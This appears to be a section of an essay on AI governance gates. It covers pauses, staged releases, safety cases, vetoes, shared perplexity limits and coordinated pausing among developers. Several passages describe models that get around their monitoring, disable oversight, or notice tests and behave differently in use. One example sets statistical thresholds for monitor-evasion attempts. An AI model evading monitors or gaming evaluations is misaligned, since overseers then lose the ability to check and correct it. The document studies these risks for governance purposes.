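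Refusing approval is easier for a gatekeeper that doesn't benefit from granting it, as Ireland's voting commission showed. An outside gatekeeper also needs the skill and access to find faults. The laboratory that approved the Dutch voting machines hadn't made them, but its tests barely looked for tampering. People sometimes stop their own work, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 and the SPICE team did with its balloon test, though both gave up fairly little.

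Clinical trials show the value of fixing criteria in advance. Horizon also had written criteria, but the two companies loosened them. Austrian voters stopped Zwentendorf without any written criteria. Such criteria seem to matter most when the gatekeeper would rather approve, and then only if the gatekeeper can't rewrite them. OpenAI, for example, was still working out which safeguards were good enough while Astra waited.

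The finished nuclear plants that never opened show that even a very late gate can stop something, if the people who control it don't care about the owner's losses. Timing matters more for a developer that judges itself, because by the time it tests a finished model, it has already paid for the training. Anthropic's latest delay comes earlier, before pretraining, the first phase of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The company is delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. A refusal at that point would save much of the cost, but the gatekeeper would have no model to test and would have to rely on forecasts and earlier models.

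AI best meets the last condition, a working alternative. If a developer decides not to release a new model, its customers can keep using the old one. But most post offices still had their older method when Horizon went ahead, so an alternative makes stopping easier but doesn't guarantee it. An alternative also helps only when a gate blocks a single model. If a regulator withdrew every model at that level of ability, a business that had handed much of its work to AI would have no easy replacement.

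### What is different about AI

A checkpoint at public release comes too late to stop harm from a developer's internal use of a model. A drug harms nobody while it sits in a warehouse, but an unreleased model may already be writing its developer's code and running experiments. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies its risk assessments to models the company has released. It covers internal use only in some cases, where a model might get around the people or systems overseeing it.

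In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz made a related objection to OpenAI's first safety framework. He pointed out that if the company stopped developing a model only once it reached the Critical risk level, it would already have a Critical model on its computers. He wanted OpenAI to stop whenever further training could plausibly take a model over that threshold.

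A developer that publishes a model's weights can't take them back, as Italy's order against DeepSeek showed. Wrong approvals are usually harder to correct than wrong refusals, and the difference is much larger here because a gatekeeper can reverse a refusal next month but can't undo the publication of weights. In *Coordinated pausing* (2023), governance researchers Alaga and Schuett proposed that developers who want to be able to pause together should not publish the weights of frontier models at all.

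Successors also arrive quickly. GPT-6.2 came out within about two months of the decision to cancel GPT-6.1. If the gatekeeper treats each new model as a separate case, it can reject several and still barely affect what the public is using by the end of the year. To hold back a dangerous ability, the gatekeeper has to apply the same criteria to every later model that has it.

Rivals can overtake a firm that waits. Anthropic has argued that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" without giving society a way to decide what should happen next. Felstead (2026) quotes this in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* and describes an appeal to all developers that also failed. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, asked them to pause for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no developer paused.

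Finally, an AI model, unlike a drug, may detect that it is being tested and behave differently than it would in use. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects future models to get better at noticing when they are being tested or trained, and the main current methods of checking their behaviour to get worse.

### The case for releasing in small steps

OpenAI is the best-known defender of releasing AI systems in order to learn from their use. Its *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that the company once expected human-level AI to arrive in a single leap. In that case, developers could prepare only by being more cautious with weak systems than those systems required, which is how OpenAI now describes its decision to hold back GPT-2. It now sees progress as a series of systems, each somewhat more useful than the last. On this view, a developer makes the next system safe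 by studying how people use and misuse the current one, and society gets time to adapt.

A limited release can expose faults that testing misses. Suppose a fault appears in one conversation in 10,000. Testers who hold 1,000 conversations have about a 90% chance of missing it, but if the first users hold a million, it will appear about 100 times. If the developer has released the model to few people, or for limited uses, it can repair the fault before many others encounter it. Waymo's trouble with construction zones came to light in roughly this way, and California could respond by closing the freeways to its cars while letting its city service continue.

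The Decoder, a technology news site, observed in *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* that this approach suits OpenAI's commercial strategy. That gives OpenAI a reason to keep believing in the approach even if the evidence changes, though it doesn't make the approach wrong. OpenAI accepts that a future model may be too risky to release despite its benefits. It might then test the model in a secure setting, limit it to trusted users, or release tools the model has developed instead of the model itself.

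### The case against small steps

In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Mowshowitz argues that AI has already changed suddenly several times and will do so again, and that many current trends in its behaviour would reverse in sufficiently capable models. If he is right, a developer could learn the wrong lesson from a long run of safe releases. OpenAI partly agrees, describing lessons from earlier models as useful but not definitive.

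Mowshowitz and OpenAI also agree that wide use reveals things that testers miss. In his comments on the 2023 framework, he wrote that no small team can draw out everything a model can do the way the internet will after release. OpenAI sees this as a reason to release models and learn from their use, while Mowshowitz favors lower thresholds, so that a model still has a safety margin after users have found what testers missed.

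Small steps can go wrong even when progress is smooth, because people grow dependent on a technology, as Collingridge described, and what they accept as safe can drift, as Vaughan found in the case of Challenger. After twenty releases, nobody may have asked whether the twentieth model would have been acceptable if a company had offered it at the start.

A defender of small steps can reply that people should judge the twentieth model differently because they have learned a lot from the previous nineteen. This reply is good if they could still go back, but weaker if they accept the model mainly because they can no longer do their work without it.

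Releasing in small steps works best for harms that are frequent, easy to notice, limited in size and repairable, such as false answers or clumsy attempts at fraud. It works badly when a single case would be a disaster, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. It also works badly for a model that hides what it is doing, for dependence that builds up over years, and for harm that happens before release. A release to a small group of trusted users, like the first stage of Astra's, provides some of the same lessons with less danger, but trusted users are unlikely to try everything criminals would.

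### Making the developer argue for safety

A safety case requires the developer to make the argument for going ahead. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to development as well as deployment, so a developer could need one before training a model further.

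Suppose a company wants its staff to use a new coding model. The top claim might be that the model won't disable the company's monitoring. The company could support this with three narrower claims: that the model lacks the access to do it, that it doesn't try to when it gets the chance, and that staff would notice and stop it within minutes. Each claim needs evidence, such as a test in which experts try to give the model more access. A reviewer can attack any part of the argument and see what would be left if that part failed.

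Hilton, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue in *Safety Cases* that a safety case could help demonstrate safety to decision-makers. OpenAI's early guidelines for training include investigations of past misbehaviour, which would stop a developer from leaving awkward incidents out of its argument. OpenAI thinks AI can't yet match the rigour of aviation because each new level of ability brings complex behaviour that engineers didn't design.

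The main weakness of a safety case is that the developer writes it and wants it to succeed. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) add that a good safety case used to be decent evidence that its writers understood the system. They fear this is ceasing to be true, because companies are rushing and AI can now produce documents that look coherent without anyone understanding them.

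The proposed remedy is a record of the basis for the decision. One part sets out the system, the decision and the argument for safety, including simplifications that are not strictly true but "true enough" for the purpose. The other part requires the person who decides to show that they can explain the argument, reason with it, predict what follows from it, challenge it and revise it, and to list what they don't understand.

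Barrett and colleagues tried this on an imaginary robotics company and on the argument of a book about AI and human extinction. They found that they could produce the records and that doing so improved the safety argument. But they haven't yet used the tests on a real decision-maker, so nobody knows whether a busy chief executive would take them or what would happen if one failed. Even a one-page record would help if it had to name the result that would have led to a refusal, which the Post Office would have found awkward to write in September 1999.

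### One model at two gates

A safety case matters most when the evidence is inconclusive, because the outcome then depends on the gate's default. Suppose the rule is that a model may try to get around its monitoring in no more than 1% of long tasks. One gatekeeper must let the model through unless the gatekeeper can show that the true rate is above 1%. Another must block the model until the developer shows that the true rate is below 1%. Both want to keep the risk of a wrong conclusion under 5%.

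Testers watch the model do 200 tasks and see three attempts, a rate of 1.5% against a limit of 1%. A model exactly at the limit would produce three or more attempts about 32% of the time, so neither gatekeeper can show whether this model is over or under the limit. The first gatekeeper lets it go on sale because blocking it requires evidence that it is over the limit, while the second holds it until there is evidence that it is under.

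| Tasks tested | Attempts seen | Gate that must object | Gate that must approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 to 5 | Released | Waits |
| 200 | 6 or more | Blocked | Waits |
| 1,000 | 0 to 4 | Released | Released |
| 1,000 | 5 to 15 | Released | Waits |
| 1,000 | 16 or more | Blocked | Waits |

With only 200 tasks, the gate that must approve can't pass any model, even one with a perfect score, because a model at the limit would get through all 200 without an attempt 13% of the time. The developer would need at least 299 tasks with no attempts. With 200 tasks, the gate that must object will still release a model 79% of the time if the model's true rate is 2%, twice the limit.

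The two gates also give the developer different incentives. If a model can be sold unless someone objects, more testing can only hurt a developer who wants to sell. But if the model needs approval first, a developer with a good one gains by testing more. For example, a model with a true failure rate of 0.2% would pass a test of 1,000 tasks about 95% of the time.

This is a strong reason to require approval where a mistake would be severe or irreversible. Where the possible harms are minor, delaying good models could easily do more harm than the approval process prevents. The calculation also holds only if the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. If it can recognise a test, even a thousand clean tasks may be weak evidence of how it will behave in use.

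### Vetoes and fixed limits

Commenting on OpenAI's 2023 framework, Mowshowitz wanted the testing team, the advisory group, the company's leaders and the board each to have a veto over risky decisions. He thought such vetoes would have prevented the Challenger launch, where the engineers could only advise. He also wanted a button for stopping work in an emergency.

Giving more groups a veto stops more unsafe models but also more safe ones. Suppose one group would approve half of unsafe models and block 10% of safe ones. If four such groups must all agree to a release and they judge independently, they would approve only 6% of unsafe models but block 34% of safe ones. In practice, four groups at the same company read the same test results and have the same employer, so they would tend to make the same mistakes.

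An outside evaluator with a veto would be more independent than a fourth internal group. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the evaluators Amodei wants inside companies would have access like that of employees. Access helps them find faults, but they also need the power to stop a release, or someone with that power who will listen to them.

Limits measured from a fixed baseline would deal with gradual drift. In its 2023 framework, OpenAI promised new tests each time the effective computing power behind a model doubled, but ten doublings multiply that power by 1,024, so frequent tests need a fixed limit too. Such a limit is hard to set because most tests soon become too easy for new models, and a limit tied to an obsolete test has no effect.

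### Limits that several developers share

Pachocki has proposed a measure that might last longer. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), he argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. A model that always split its prediction evenly between two continuations would have a perplexity of 2. He expects transformative new abilities once the logarithm of perplexity falls to about 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to agree not to go below a set perplexity until they reach a specific milestone, such as a new monitoring method that can replace reading models' written reasoning.

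Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that a limit on the average score per token would treat companies' models differently. Models read text in pieces called tokens, and Anthropic's models split each word into more tokens than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models find a passage equally hard to predict, each with a total logarithmic score of 105. A model that divides the passage into 150 tokens averages 0.70 per token, while one that divides it into 200 averages about 0.53 and so appears to be far past the limit. Measuring per word would fix this, and OpenAI staff quickly replied that they had not meant a specific formula.

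Other objections are harder to answer. Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, argued that a developer could deliberately worsen its score while barely reducing the abilities it cares about. A limit on pretraining wouldn't restrict the later training that makes a model good at particular tasks. Researchers would also keep finding better methods during the wait, so progress could jump when the limit was lifted or when someone stole the methods. He would rather limit computing power or require a delay before deployment.

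On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, turned the idea into a broader proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*. They want "evolving limits" on how far superintelligence can exceed human ability. A developer would have to show that its safeguards are sufficient before passing each threshold. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

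The proposal would make waiting the default and put the burden of proof on the developer. But Constantin notes that it doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. In a short commentary on the post, Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on online learning, called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh if the details follow, but without a fixed rule for changing it, an evolving limit could drift like any other.

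Alaga and Schuett worked out many of the missing details three years earlier. Under their proposal, when a model fails tests for dangerous abilities, its developer stops training and deploying it, and other developers are told. They then pause work on similar models, restrict access to those already in use, and hold back related research. Work resumes only after the first developer has investigated and added safeguards. The standard for restarting could be higher than the one for stopping.

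"Coordinated Pausing" describes four versions of a scheme for pausing AI development after a model fails a test. Pausing could be voluntary, required by a contract between developers, triggered by an auditor, or required by law. The paper describes the auditor version as especially promising. Each developer would sign an agreement with the same auditor, who would run the tests, tell the other developers about a failure and decide when work could restart. This would meet most of the conditions for an effective gate, but the companies would have to give one organisation the power to cost them billions. If they used several auditors instead, a company that was behind might try to trigger a pause so that it could catch up.

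Under this scheme, OpenAI's August 2026 warning about Astra could have paused similar models at other companies. Instead, Anthropic argued the same month that its own models didn't need a pause.

American competition law is another obstacle. Courts usually treat an agreement between rivals to limit output as illegal without considering its purpose, and the Supreme Court once rejected an association of engineers' argument that safety justified limiting competition. According to Felstead, a purely voluntary pause carries little legal risk, a contract between developers carries the most, and a shared auditor falls somewhere between. The commitments, checks and penalties that make a pause work are also evidence of an illegal agreement. A law that required developers to stop at certain thresholds would largely solve this, because they would be obeying the law rather than agreeing with each other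 to stop.

Such a law would bind only developers within its jurisdiction. Lifland thinks the slowdown he wants would last far longer than America's lead over China, so it would probably need international agreement. Anthropic's own conditions for a pause also require international coordination, with well-resourced developers in several countries stopping under the same conditions and verifying that the others have stopped.
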